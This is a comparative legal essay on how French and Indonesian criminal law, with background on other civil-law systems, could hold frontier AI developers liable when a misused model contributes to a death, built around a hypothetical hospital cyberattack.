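# Corporate criminal liability in civil-law countries and its application to developers of frontier AI models

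## What a criminal case against an AI company has to establish

Corporate criminal liability means that a company itself, not only its managers and employees, can be convicted and punished for a crime. English and American courts have accepted the idea for more than a century. Civil-law countries adopted it later and on differing terms, and Germany still rejects it. A newer question is whether their rules could apply to frontier developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and people use them in ways the developer did not choose. If someone is killed as a result, a prosecutor has to connect the death to a company whose staff never met the victim or the attacker.

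### Codes, statutes and personal guilt

Judges in civil-law systems start from codes, in which a legislature sets out the law systematically, and give earlier judgments less formal weight than English or American judges do. One principle of their criminal codes is that there is no crime without a statute. Article 103 of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, allows punishment for an act only if the law defined it as an offence before it was committed. A prosecutor therefore cannot extend an old offence by analogy to cover a new technology.

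The other principle is that punishment requires personal guilt. Germany's constitutional court applied a very strong form of it in December 2015, when it set aside a decision to extradite a US citizen whom a Florence court had sentenced in his absence to thirty years in prison. In its summary of the order, *Protection of fundamental rights in individual cases is ensured* (2016), the court explained that any criminal sanction requires proof of the offender's own guilt in a proper procedure. The judges derived this requirement from human dignity, so neither a constitutional amendment nor European Union law could override it.

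A rule of personal guilt is hard to apply to a company, which acts only through people and has no mind of its own to form an intention. To convict the company, a court must attribute an employee's conduct and state of mind to it, which the rule seems to forbid. The fine then falls on shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong. *Corporate Criminal Liability in Indonesia* (Maradona, 2018), which compares Indonesian and Dutch law, collects these objections. Lawyers summarize them in the maxim *societas delinquere non potest*, "a company cannot commit a crime".

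The maxim is in Latin, but Allahverdiyev and Othman (2022) conclude in *Verbandssanktionengesetz*, a study of a failed German bill, that nobody can now establish whether Roman law followed it. They also note that medieval canon law did punish corporations. Maradona credits the principle to Pope Innocent IV, who wanted to stop towns and other bodies from being excommunicated for the wrongs of individuals within them. As late as 1670, a French royal ordinance provided for criminal sanctions against corporations.

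Legal opinion turned against punishing corporations around 1800. The German criminal lawyer Feuerbach attacked the practice, and the jurist Savigny taught that a corporation is a legal fiction that could owe money but could not commit a crime. The French criminal code of 1810 left corporations out. German legislators drafting their code in 1870 kept a concept of personal guilt that no corporation could satisfy (Böse 2011). The Dutch code of 1886 also followed Savigny. A colonial version of it took effect in the Dutch East Indies in 1918, and Indonesia kept that version as its criminal code after independence.

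Industrial accidents, pollution and fraud gradually weakened the consensus against corporate criminal liability. The Netherlands made companies liable for economic offences in 1951 and for all offences in 1976. France followed in 1994, at first only for offences whose statutes provided for it, and extended liability to offences in general from the end of 2005. Tiedemann, a German scholar of economic crime, dates the change to 2003 in Switzerland and 2010 in Spain. Italy introduced corporate liability in 2001, which its legislature labelled administrative, although criminal courts decide the cases. Indonesia added corporate liability to a series of special statutes, but its general criminal code did not include it until a new code came into force in January 2026.

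According to Iwao's *Corporate Crime in Japan* (2022), Japan has for nearly a century punished companies only under statutes that contain a dual liability clause, which punishes the company along with the employee who broke the statute. Close to 700 laws contain such clauses, but the Penal Code does not. South Korea uses the same type of clause. Germany has declined to create corporate crimes, though its authorities can impose regulatory fines on companies. The bill that Allahverdiyev and Othman studied would have introduced a separate law of corporate sanctions there, but it failed in 2021.

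Outside pressure was a major reason countries adopted corporate liability in these years. A 1997 treaty against the bribery of foreign officials obliged its members to make companies liable in some form. In 2016 the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that hosts the treaty's monitoring body, reviewed 41 member countries and found that 16 had no established system of corporate liability before the treaty. By 2016, 27 had adopted criminal liability and 11 a non-criminal form.

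None of this refuted the old objection, but legislators mostly decided that the need for corporate liability outweighed it. Opening a conference in 1998, the German criminal lawyer Albin Eser suggested that leaving corporate crime unsanctioned may result in "organised individual non-responsibility", in which an organisation spreads a decision so thinly that no one person answers for it (Eser, Heine and Huber, 1999, *Criminal Responsibility of Legal and Collective Entities*). The philosopher Peter French tried to answer the objection directly, arguing that a company has its own procedures for reaching decisions, so a policy that emerges from them is the company's intention. Another philosopher, Manuel Velasquez, replied that only the people inside a company ever act or intend anything. Two legal constructions are available. One transfers an officer's guilt to the company, and the other blames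 the company for how it organised itself. The German scholar Thomas Weigend reviewed both in *Societas delinquere non potest* (2008) and found neither completely convincing. Civil-law countries have based their rules on one or the other, or on a mixture of both.

### Compensation, regulators' fines and punishment

A company can face three kinds of proceedings, sometimes over the same event. Victims can sue for compensation, which is based on their loss and meant to repair it. A regulator can fine the company for breaking a rule, such as a duty to test a product or report an accident, even if no one was harmed. A criminal court can convict the company, and a conviction expresses blame on behalf of the public.

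The guilt principle applies because a criminal conviction assigns blame. Tiedemann explains the appeal of administrative fines by their lower threshold, since they require only what Tiedemann calls social guilt, not the ethical guilt of an individual. Administrative fines are not necessarily smaller than criminal fines. A company cannot commit a crime in Germany, but the German engineering group Siemens agreed in 2008 to pay a fine of €395 million there over bribery, according to *Liability of Legal Persons for Corruption Offences*, a Council of Europe manual (Hoppe, Polaine and colleagues, 2020). Statutes often cap criminal fines. Maradona points out that a company can work out the maximum in advance and compare it with the profit, whereas compensation grows with the damage. A criminal case adds stigma, which may begin with the investigation and outlast an acquittal, and the chance that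 individual managers go to prison.

### The hospital case

No single person makes and releases a frontier model. One group of engineers selects the data and trains the model. Another tests it for dangerous abilities and writes up the results. Executives or a committee decide whether to release it and under what conditions. Other teams build filters that block certain requests and answers, and others monitor use after launch. Outside businesses buy access, connect the model to their own products and add instructions that the developer may never see.

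The hospital case, a hypothetical with fixed facts, is used here to compare how eight countries would treat an AI company. A developer in the United States has subsidiaries in France, Indonesia, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Before the launch of a new general-purpose model, its testers write a report warning that the model gives usable help with attacks on hospital computer systems. The developer's release committee receives the report and approves the launch with a filter meant to block such help. The filter fails. A user with no tie to the developer uses the model's help to disable a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. Nobody at the developer wants an attack. The hospital is in whichever of the eight countries is under discussion.

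*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) defines a cause broadly, as any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the user, the people who trained the model, the committee that approved it and whoever built the filter all caused the death. Criminal courts apply narrower tests, but this example shows why causation alone cannot identify a defendant. The paper therefore separates causal responsibility from the responsibility that comes with a role, from legal liability and from moral blame. A member of the monitoring team may have had the job of spotting the attack without being criminally liable for missing it. The model cannot be the defendant, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

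In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou (2024) calls this the problem of many hands and notes that it is not unique to AI. The complexity of decisions inside large firms has long been a main argument for corporate liability. AI adds unpredictability, because a system's output may differ from what its designers envisaged. When this breaks the link between a human choice and the harm, Sachoulidou would rather accept a gap in responsibility than convict someone just to have a culprit. The hospital case is less extreme, because the developer's own testers had predicted this kind of harm in writing.

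### Degrees of fault

Civil-law codes grade fault by what a person knew and what attitude they took. Intent combines knowledge with will. A person acts intentionally when they aim at a result or know that it will follow and, in many systems, when they see it as a real possibility and accept it (*dolus eventualis*). Negligence is the failure to take the care required against a harm that one could have foreseen and avoided. It is conscious when the person saw the danger but trusted that nothing would happen. In ordinary, or unconscious, negligence, the person did not think of the danger but could and should have.

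Three members of the release committee could cast the same vote with different grades of fault. One reads the warning, expects the filter to fail eventually, and votes for the launch because a rival is about to release its own model, accepting the risk to hospitals. That comes close to *dolus eventualis*. Another reads the warning and sincerely believes that the filter will hold, which points to conscious negligence if the belief was careless. A third never opens the report, and a court would ask whether a careful person in that position would have read it. Sachoulidou doubts that a general awareness that AI can do damage is enough for intent. She also insists that a person is not negligent if they could not have foreseen the harm. The grade matters because criminal codes commonly punish negligence only where the provision on the particular offence says so, and less severely than intent.

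Strict liability and vicarious liability do not depend on the defendant's own state of mind. Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove any fault. Iwao summarises reports by Japan's economy ministry that propose strict liability for accidents involving highly uncertain products and services, including AI. The reports also propose agreements to suspend the prosecution of companies that help investigators and improve their products. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's act because of the relationship between them, usually employment. US federal law uses it to hold companies criminally liable. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railway's conviction because a manager and an assistant manager had given a sugar shipper an illegal discount in the course of their jobs.

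A South Korean judgment shows how hard it is to combine that approach with the guilt principle. A statute imposed the same prison sentence on a business owner as on an employee who practised medicine without a licence, even if the owner had neither taken part nor supervised badly. In *Statutory Provision Punishing Both Sides in Unlicensed Medical Practice* (2007), the Constitutional Court struck the provision down by eight votes to one. Four of the eight relied only on the rule that nobody may suffer criminal punishment without responsibility. The other four added that even a negligent owner did not deserve the same sentence as the deliberate offender, which ranged from two years to life. The dissenting judge would have saved the statute by reading into it a requirement of negligent supervision. All nine therefore accepted that punishing an employer requires some fault of the employer's own,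 and civil-law rules on companies have to supply an equivalent.

### The steps of a case

A prosecutor must first identify a statute that already made the conduct or its result a crime. In the hospital case, the obvious offence is causing death by negligence, but it is far from certain that the facts meet its requirements. The user also committed a crime by carrying out the attack, but that helps a case against the developer only if somebody there was criminally involved in the attack or committed a separate offence.

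The prosecution must then establish the fault that makes the company liable. In most systems this is an underlying offence, meaning a crime or regulatory breach by an individual inside or close to the company. The alternative is organisational fault, which is blame for how the company was run and does not depend on one person's state of mind. Hoppe and colleagues describe a drawback of the first route. Where the law covers only offences by the head of the company, the company goes free if the prosecution cannot prove that individual's fault. The law can require an underlying offence without requiring that anyone be convicted of it, and in its 2009 recommendation on foreign bribery the OECD tells countries not to limit corporate liability to cases in which they have prosecuted or convicted the person responsible.

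The next element is attribution, the legal rule by which a person's act or fault counts as the company's. The rule differs among the eight countries. In France, the person must be an organ or representative of the company; in Indonesia, someone in a functional position; and in Germany, a manager whose offence or poor supervision can support a fine. In Japan and South Korea, the first question is whether the particular statute has a dual liability clause. Italy, Spain and Switzerland give more weight to the company's organisation. A vote by the release committee may therefore count as the developer's own act in one country but not in another.

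The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant and the offence. The committee met in the United States, the patient died elsewhere, and the local subsidiary, though the easiest company to summon, did not approve the launch. The court considers the penalty only after all these requirements are met. It cannot imprison a company, and in Japan it can only impose a fine.

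## France: offences committed by a company's organs or representatives

In France, a company's criminal liability depends on an offence by someone who acts for it. Article 121-1 of the French penal code, the *Code pénal* (2025), makes people responsible only for their own acts. Article 121-2 makes companies responsible for offences that their organs or representatives commit on their behalf. French lawyers call this liability "by reflection" or "by ricochet", according to the *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020* (2020), published by the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. The number of companies and other legal persons convicted each year rose from 669 in 2002 to 3,140 in 2015. About one case in eight in 2015 concerned unintentional death or injury.

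### The elements of Article 121-2

The article applies to every legal person except the state, including associations, trade unions and political parties as well as companies. Local authorities are liable only for activities they could have contracted out. Foreign companies can be prosecuted too. In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Liability can pass to a company that absorbs the offender in a merger, under case law that JSS's *Responsabilité pénale de la société absorbante et fraude à la loi* (2026) dates to November 2020.

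A law of March 2004 made corporate liability general, so prosecutors no longer need a specific provision on companies for each offence. Companies can be liable for attempts and complicity as well as completed offences. The main exception is for press offences and some others, such as glorifying terrorism, that follow the same rules on who is responsible. This exception matters for model-generated text, as in the Paris investigation of X and the AI developer xAI.

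The code does not define organs or representatives. The commentary describes an organ as any person or body that the law or the company's articles put in charge of its administration, management or supervision, usually a chief executive or board of directors. Courts also accept people who run a company in practice without holding the title. A representative is someone with power to act in the company's name, including court-appointed administrators and, more importantly here, employees to whom the company has validly delegated powers. In a 1990s ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government explained that an ordinary employee without such power does not make the company liable, even if the company profits from the offence.

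The requirement that the person act "on behalf of" the company is easy to meet, because it excludes only acts done for exclusively personal ends. In January 2020, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, held that a person with a personal motive can also be acting for the company. An executive who approves a product launch to earn a bonus, for example, still acts for the company.

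The last paragraph of Article 121-2 allows both the company and the individual to be convicted. Prosecutors may charge both or only the company, and a court may convict the company after acquitting the individual. Charging both the company and its legal representative creates a conflict of interest, because that person normally represents the company in court. Jacques Toubon, a member of parliament, warned in 1992 that an executive in this position would blame the company as much as possible. Judges had to appoint an outside representative in such cases until 2000, when the appointment became optional.

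### Identifying the organ or representative

The prosecution must show that the person who committed the offence was an organ or representative of the company at the time. This is difficult after an accident, when small failures at several levels of a firm may have combined. The prosecution does not have to prove any separate fault of the company.

The Cour de cassation at first strictly applied the requirement that a company's organ or representative commit the offence. In January 2000 it quashed a judgment against the national railway, SNCF, over a fatal accident because the lower court's findings were not specific enough. That court had found that SNCF was negligent either itself or through the staff who controlled the relevant decisions. The Cour de cassation relaxed its position in June 2006, when it held in a workplace accident case that the company could not complain that no offender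 had been named, because only its organs or representatives could have committed the offence. Two years later it applied similar reasoning to an intentional offence that formed part of the defendants' commercial policy.

These rulings came close to presuming the fact that Article 121-2 requires the prosecution to prove. The court moved away from this approach in October 2011, when it quashed the conviction of the electricity company EDF over a worker's death because the appeal judges had blamed certain employees without examining whether their status and powers made them representatives. Soulier Avocats, a French law firm, also describes the court as moving from a strict rule to a presumption and back. The Conseil constitutionnel's commentary cites a December 2019 ruling as an example of the strict position.

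The organ that a court identifies can itself be a company. In a June decision, the Cour de cassation (2022) upheld the conviction of a French company after a shredding machine injured a worker at its textile plant. The machine lacked a guard, and the plant had no procedure for clearing jams. The site director had no valid delegation of powers, so the director's negligence could not count as the company's. But the company's president was a Spanish holding company, which the appeal judges treated as the organ. The Cour de cassation accepted this as sufficient identification.

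The Cour de cassation overturned the holding company's conviction and sent that part of the case back for a new hearing. The appeal judges had reasoned that the subsidiary committed the offence on behalf of its parent. But they had found that the parent represented the subsidiary, and nothing showed that the subsidiary represented the parent. A parent company is therefore not guilty of its subsidiary's offence merely because it owns or runs the subsidiary.

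### Delegated powers and corporate groups

The head of a large firm cannot personally supervise every workshop or laboratory. French courts, mostly in cases about safety at work, therefore allow the head to delegate responsibility for a defined area to someone with the competence, authority and means to handle it. A valid delegation transfers the head's criminal responsibility for that area to the delegate and makes the delegate a representative of the company. Delegation can thus protect the head, but the company remains exposed because the delegate's offences count as its own. If the delegate lacks real authority or resources, the head remains responsible, as at the textile plant.

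The position is less clear when the person works for another company in the same group. An examination paper from the French labour ministry (Ministère du Travail, 2025) reproduces a defence argument from a construction case. The defence argued that the Cour de cassation had accepted delegation to an outsider only when the head of a group delegated to the head of another group company over whom he had authority.

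The Cour de cassation (2021) went much further in a bribery case against Alcatel-Lucent, the holding company of a telecoms group. Between 2001 and 2004 a subsidiary had won contracts worth almost $300 million in Costa Rica, and the group had paid officials there through consultants. Alcatel ran its business through divisions and regions that cut across its legal structure. Someone employed by the Spanish subsidiary might take orders from people in several other subsidiaries, or give orders to them. Before the group hired a consultant, several managers had to sign forms, and a Risk Assessment Committee of group executives had to approve a profitability estimate that included the consultants' commissions.

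The trial court acquitted the holding company because it could not identify an organ or representative that had acted fraudulently. The appeal court convicted it, and the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction in June 2021. Three employees of subsidiaries were *de facto* representatives of the parent because of the group's structure and the tasks it had given them. They did not need a legal tie to the parent or a delegation of powers to qualify. The committee was an organ of the parent because its role led it to approve illicit payments for the group. The company had argued that the committee had no decision-making power, but the appeal judges replied that its approval set off the rest of the paperwork and covered the commissions.

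Gide, another French law firm, called this a "questionable interpretation" of Article 121-2, because neither the law nor the company's articles provided for the committee. The criticism has force, because Article 111-4 requires judges to interpret criminal law strictly. The facts were unusually bad for the company, since the appeal judges had found that illegal payments in several regions were group policy and that many executives knew in general terms where the money went. The Cour de cassation deferred to those findings, so the ruling does not make every internal committee an organ. For companies organised like Alcatel, however, it makes actual authority more important than which company a contract names as employer.

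### Negligence under Article 121-3

Once the prosecution has identified an organ or representative, it must prove that this person or body was at fault. Article 121-3 sets the usual rule that an offence requires intent unless the provision defining it lets negligence suffice. Normal care depends on the person's duties, skills, powers and resources, so a safety director with a large budget has to do more than a junior engineer.

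A law of 10 July 2000 added a further condition for individuals who caused the harm only indirectly. The condition applies to people who helped create the situation that made the harm possible, or who failed to take steps that would have prevented it. They are guilty only if they did one of two things:

- they broke, in a manifestly deliberate way, a specific duty of care or safety laid down by statute or regulation; or
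- they committed a serious fault (*faute caractérisée*) that exposed others to a particularly grave risk of which they could not have been unaware.

The condition protects only natural persons. If a chief executive's ordinary carelessness contributes indirectly to a death, the chief executive is not guilty of manslaughter, but the company can be. This is one of the few situations in which French law separates the company's liability from that of the person who acted for it. Parliament intended this result, because it wanted to reduce the risk of prosecution for individuals who had not directly caused harm while keeping companies liable. In 2017 a defendant argued that the difference breached the constitutional principle of equality. The Cour de cassation found the argument too weak to refer to the Conseil constitutionnel, because natural and legal persons are in different situations.

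In the textile case, the appeal judges found that the site director had not committed the kind of serious fault that Article 121-3 requires, but they convicted the company over the same accident.

A much larger example is the crash of Air France flight AF447 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris in June 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes, and the pilots lost control of the Airbus aircraft. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court's summary of the judgment lists no other defendants (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

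*Les fautes retenues* (2026), the same court's list of their failings, includes no intentional wrongdoing. Airbus had underrated the danger of the probe failures and been slow to inform airlines. Its cockpit display did not promptly explain the fault, and it had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. Air France had not trained its crews for the situation and had made poor use of their reports of earlier incidents. The judges described each failing as negligence that contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the deaths. An individual could not have been convicted for such indirect negligence unless the court also found a deliberate breach or serious fault.

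The case also shows that the lower threshold does not make conviction easy. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, and a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. The trial court found careless errors but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, so the appeal court's convictions were not yet final.

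### Attribution in the hospital case

Even if a French court found that launching the model was negligent and contributed to the patient's death, it would still have to attribute the negligence to the company being prosecuted. The US developer and its French subsidiary are separate companies, and the question of attribution has a different answer for each.

The release committee is the strongest link to the US developer. If senior executives sit on it and its vote launches the model, it closely resembles Alcatel's Risk Assessment Committee. It also received the testers' warning before it voted. Since an organ can be a collective body, the prosecution could probably rely on the committee's decision without proving what each member had read. The fact that some members had employment contracts with other companies in the group might not matter either. The defence would reply that Alcatel's committee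 had approved payments as part of a scheme that its members broadly understood, whereas this one made a technical judgment about a filter. But that argument is mainly about fault and doesn't show that the committee lacked the power to decide. If the committee only gives advice, the organ is instead the chief executive or board that made the decision, and the prosecution has to prove negligence at that level.

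A head of safety counts as a representative only with a real delegation of powers, and the job title is weak evidence of one. A court would look for technical competence, a sufficient budget and staff, and the authority to delay or stop a launch. If commercial managers can overrule the head of safety, the delegation is probably invalid and responsibility remains with the company's management. Even with a valid delegation, there is no offence to attribute to the company unless the head of safety did something wrong. If the head of safety passed on the warning and opposed the launch, the prosecution would have to show an offence by another organ or representative. The testers who wrote the report are ordinary employees, so their mistakes would not make the company criminally liable.

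An executive of the US developer who approved the launch is an organ or representative of that company, so the prosecution would not need the bolder reasoning of the Alcatel ruling. Using the same executive's conduct against the French subsidiary would be much harder. The prosecution could try to show that the executive ran the subsidiary in practice, or that the US developer held its presidency, as the Spanish company did at the textile plant. It would then have to show that the launch decision was also made on the subsidiary's behalf. A subsidiary that only sells subscriptions or lobbies the government would have a strong argument that it was not. If the subsidiary had adapted the model for French hospitals or handled French security complaints, the prosecution might be able to rely on negligence by the subsidiary's own management instead of the launch decision.

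### Diffuse decisions

Critics argue that the identification requirement benefits companies whose decisions are thinly spread, a problem Eser warned of in 1998, because no single organ or representative may have committed the whole offence. The Alcatel trial ended this way at first instance. The hospital case would raise the same problem if the testers' report had stopped with a middle manager. The committee would then have approved the launch without knowing of the danger, and the people who knew of it would not have been representatives.

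French judges have responded mainly by reading the article broadly. In the Alcatel case, the appeal court treated the number of forms and signatures as evidence against the company. It found that the procedure's only purpose was to dilute responsibility and make illegal payments look legal. The trial court had looked for a single fraudulent decision-maker and found none, but the Cour de cassation combined the acts of three employees and a committee. The ministerial answer of the 1990s gave a similar reason for including people who manage a company without formal office, because companies could otherwise gain immunity by appointing figureheads.

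Others defend the requirement that an organ or representative commit the offence. Boeringer and Millerand, two practitioners, argue that the wording of Article 121-2 supports holding the company liable through those who represent it. On this view, a company cannot be careless on its own, and a court that convicts it without finding a human fault has invented one. The reply to the problem of diffused responsibility is that the prosecution already has little to prove in negligence cases. It need not convict the individual or prove a serious fault, and an organ may be negligent because it failed to ensure that warnings could reach it.

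That argument would probably cover the changed hospital case, and the findings against Air France over its handling of crew reports lend it some support. But the argument works only if the court examines what a particular organ should have done. If the judges infer negligent management just because a warning went astray, they are again applying the presumption that the Cour de cassation abandoned in 2011.

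## Indonesia: functional position, company policy and failure to prevent

Indonesia's new Criminal Code gives prosecutors more ways than French law does to connect an offence to a company, including the company's failure to take preventive steps. A French court can punish a company for ignoring a warning only if it finds that an organ or representative was at fault.

Until 2 January 2026, companies were liable only under special statutes, such as those on corruption, money laundering and the environment, so a company could not be guilty of causing death by negligence. The rules for companies differed between these statutes, which Maradona thought caused difficulty, and the 1981 criminal procedure code had no express rules for trying companies.

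The Supreme Court responded with Regulation 13/2016, which covered both procedure and fault. *Indonesia's New KUHAP (2025)*, a guide to the new procedure code by the consultancy Seven Stones Indonesia, calls the regulation a stop-gap. Under it, judges could consider whether the company had benefited from the offence, let it happen, or failed to take the steps needed to prevent it. But a court regulation could not make companies liable for an offence that applied only to people.

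The new Criminal Code, Law 1/2023, removed that limit. According to its elucidation, the official commentary that accompanies an Indonesian statute, corporate liability now applies to offences in general, inside and outside the Code (Republik Indonesia, 2023). On the day the Code took effect, Law 1/2026 amended it, changing several of the rules on companies (Republik Indonesia, 2026), so some guides from 2025 are already out of date.

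The Code is not retroactive. If the developer in the hospital case had launched its model in 2025 and the patient had died in 2026, the defence would argue that the old law applied. The prosecution would probably have to rely on the developer's conduct after the Code took effect, such as a decision to keep selling the model while its filter was failing.

### Whose offence counts

Article 45 makes corporations subjects of criminal law. The term covers limited companies, foundations, cooperatives and state-owned enterprises, as well as partnerships and associations that are not legal persons.

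Under Article 46, a corporate offence is one committed by a manager in a functional position or by someone who acts for the company under an employment contract or another relationship. The person must act on the company's behalf or in its interest, and within the scope of its business. According to Makarim's *Corporate Crime Under the New Criminal Code Regime* (2025), a law firm's briefing, the words "in its interest" and the scope-of-business requirement are new compared with the 2016 regulation.

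A functional position carries power to represent the company, decide for it or supervise it. The elucidation joins these powers with "and", but Makarim's summary uses "or". The difference could matter for a head of safety who supervises the testers but cannot sign contracts for the company.

Article 46 is broader than the French rule because it includes ordinary employees. Its elucidation suggests a narrower rule, since it derives the company's fault from the fault of managers in functional positions. A court could reconcile the two by accepting an engineer's act as the company's conduct but requiring a manager to be at fault. It could also hold that an elucidation cannot narrow the article it explains, in which case the engineer's own negligence would be enough.

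In either case, someone must be at fault, because Article 36 allows punishment only for intentional acts or, where a statute expressly provides for it, negligent ones.

Under Article 47, people outside the company's formal structure who can control it can also commit a corporate offence. They may be order-givers, controllers or beneficial owners, meaning those who ultimately profit from the company. A founder who has resigned every office but still decides what the company releases could therefore commit such an offence. Under Article 50, the company can use the defences available to its managers and controllers if those defences relate directly to the offence charged.

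### The conditions of Article 48

An offence under Article 46 or 47 does not automatically make the company responsible. Article 48 of the *Kitab Undang-Undang Hukum Pidana*, the Code's Indonesian title, lists five conditions:

- the offence falls within the scope of the company's business, as its articles of association or other applicable rules define it;
- the offence benefits the company unlawfully;
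- the company has accepted the offence as its policy;
- the company has not taken the steps needed to prevent offences, prevent greater harm and ensure compliance with the law; and/or
- the company has let the offence happen.

The conditions are alternatives, since the Indonesian text joins them with *dan/atau* ("and/or"), which Law 1/2026 did not change. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the New Criminal Code* (Umai and Sitompul, 2026) also concludes that one condition is enough. Requiring all of them would make little sense for negligence, because accidents are rarely the result of a company policy to cause them.

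The trouble with this reading is that the last four conditions of Article 48 would hardly matter. Article 46 already requires the offence to fall within the company's business, so nearly every offence that passes Article 46 will also satisfy the first condition of Article 48. A company with an excellent compliance programme could then be convicted because one employee committed an offence at work, which is close to vicarious liability under US federal law.

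Defence lawyers can point out that under Article 48 a company "can" be responsible if a condition is met, which leaves the judge some discretion. They can also cite the elucidation, which keeps "no punishment without fault" as one of the main principles of the Code. A judge could rely on both to require some failing by the company beyond the fact that the offence happened in the course of business.

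### The Dutch model

The elucidation describes "decolonialisation" as the original mission of the new Code, but the Code's rules on companies closely resemble Dutch law. Article 51 of the Dutch criminal code, which Maradona quotes in translation, begins by stating that both natural persons and corporations can commit offences. Prosecutors can charge the corporation, the people who ordered the offence or actually directed it, or all of them together. Those people clearly correspond to the order-givers and controllers in the Indonesian Code.

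Article 51 does not explain when an offence is the corporation's own. The Dutch Supreme Court dealt with that question in October 2003 in a case about liquid manure, known as *Drijfmest*. It held that a company commits an offence if the conduct can reasonably be attributed to it, and that an important guide is whether the conduct took place within the company's sphere. One or more of four circumstances may show this:

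- the person who acted, or failed to act, worked for the company, as an employee or otherwise;
- the conduct was part of the company's normal business;
- the conduct was useful to that business; or
- the company could decide whether the conduct took place, and it accepted this or similar conduct.

Acceptance in Dutch law includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct. The third and fourth conditions of Article 48, on policy and prevention, therefore correspond to a single Dutch criterion.

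The main difference is that the Dutch circumstances help a judge decide whether attribution is reasonable, while Article 48 has no general test of reasonableness. A Dutch judge can find that an act was part of normal business and still decide that attributing it to the company would be unreasonable. Where the offence requires intent or negligence, Dutch courts must also establish the company's intent or negligence separately. If Indonesian judges used their discretion to add a reasonableness test, they would largely solve the problem of the first condition.

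### Attribution in the hospital case

The user who attacks the hospital does not act on the developer's behalf or in its interest, so the attack is not a corporate offence under Article 46, even though the user has a contract with the developer. Article 48 does not make the developer liable either, because it sets conditions for attributing an offence and does not create a separate crime of failing to prevent one. The prosecution must therefore prove that someone at the developer committed an offence, most likely causing death by negligence.

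If such an offence existed, it would be easier than in France to attribute it to the company through the release committee. The committee's members have power to decide for the company, so they probably hold functional positions. Even if the committee only gave advice, its members would be employees acting within the company's business, and the prosecution would not have to prove that the committee was an organ of the company. The engineer who built the filter could also be the offender, though the elucidation might then require fault by a manager too.

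The developer's business is training and releasing models, so the first condition of Article 48, on scope of business, is met. A cautious prosecutor would still try to prove another condition in case the court found the first insufficient on its own.

Unlawful benefit looks difficult to establish. The launch brought in revenue, but selling access to a model is lawful. The argument would be stronger if the developer had saved money by skipping a test that a statute required.

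The prosecution would use the committee's minutes and the company's release rules to show that the company accepted the offence as policy. A standing practice of launching models before anyone had checked the filters might count as acceptance, but one mistaken vote probably would not. The company's published safety policy could help its defence if it followed the policy, or help the prosecution if it regularly granted itself exceptions.

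The condition on preventive steps fits the facts best. For a model developer, such steps could include:

- trying the filter against the attacks that the testers had described;
- limiting the model's hacking abilities to vetted users;
- watching for misuse after launch; and
- being ready to withdraw the model quickly.

Article 48 refers to preventing greater harm as well as offences, so what the developer did after launch also matters. The developer tested the model and installed a filter, and the filter's failure does not prove that these steps were inadequate. But the developer would have a weak case if its committee never asked whether the filter stopped the attacks in the report. Legal Era's *Indonesia Introduces New Criminal Code, and Corporations Must Be More Cautious* advises that companies must be able to show that management both adopted and enforced its controls. Because the conditions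 are alternatives, however, a developer with convincing evidence of prevention could still be liable under another condition.

Umai and Sitompul translate the last condition as "knowingly" allowing the crime. The Indonesian text has no word for "knowingly", although the verb *membiarkan*, to let something happen, suggests some awareness. The testers had warned of a danger, which does not show that managers knew an offence was taking place. The condition would fit better if managers had done nothing after the monitoring team reported that users were getting past the filter.

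These arguments concern the US developer. The Indonesian subsidiary did not approve the launch, but it might still be liable under Article 47. The US developer controls the subsidiary from outside its formal structure, so the developer's decision to launch might count as the subsidiary's offence. This reading assumes that a "controller" can be a company. The decision would also need a real connection with the subsidiary's business, and a subsidiary that only sells subscriptions could deny that connection, as it could in France.

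### Vicarious liability for AI developers

Some Indonesian scholarship proposes a simpler way to hold the developer liable. Taniady (2025), in *AI-Induced Fatalities*, starts from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued for compensation, and Taniady uses the facts to ask how criminal law should respond. An AI system cannot have a guilty mind, so Taniady concludes that criminal liability must pass to the developer or provider through vicarious liability.

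Taniady finds support in Indonesia's law on electronic transactions, which defines an "electronic agent" as a device that acts automatically within an electronic system and is operated by a person or company. Taniady treats a chatbot as such an agent. Government Regulation 71/2019 requires operators to run their systems reliably and securely and makes them responsible for how the systems work.

Article 37 poses a difficulty because, in the 2023 version of the *Kitab Undang-Undang Hukum Pidana*, it allowed exceptions to the fault requirement only "where a statute so provides". The two exceptions were strict liability and vicarious liability. The elucidation described vicarious liability as a superior answering for subordinates. Because both exceptions depart from Article 36, only the legislature could decide which offences justified them. Taniady does not identify a statute that makes AI developers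 vicariously liable for crimes.

Even with such a statute, the theory would have been hard to apply because of the wording, since vicarious liability requires an offence by another person. An AI system is not a person in Indonesian law, and on Taniady's own argument it cannot commit an offence that requires a guilty mind, so there is no liability to transfer to the developer.

Law 1/2026 deleted the vicarious part of Article 37 about five months after Taniady's article appeared. The legislature gave no reason, and the elucidation to the new version reads only "sufficiently clear". A special statute might still introduce vicarious liability for particular offences, but the Code no longer provides a general basis for it.

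Regulation 71/2019 cannot fill the gap either. Law 1/2026 restates the rule that only statutes and regional regulations may contain criminal provisions, and a government regulation is neither. A judge could still use the regulation's duties as evidence of how a careful operator behaves. Where a statute on administrative matters contains criminal penalties, another new rule requires the authorities to try guidance and administrative sanctions first. The elucidation gives the data protection law as an example, so an AI developer that mishandled personal data would not normally face criminal sanctions at once.

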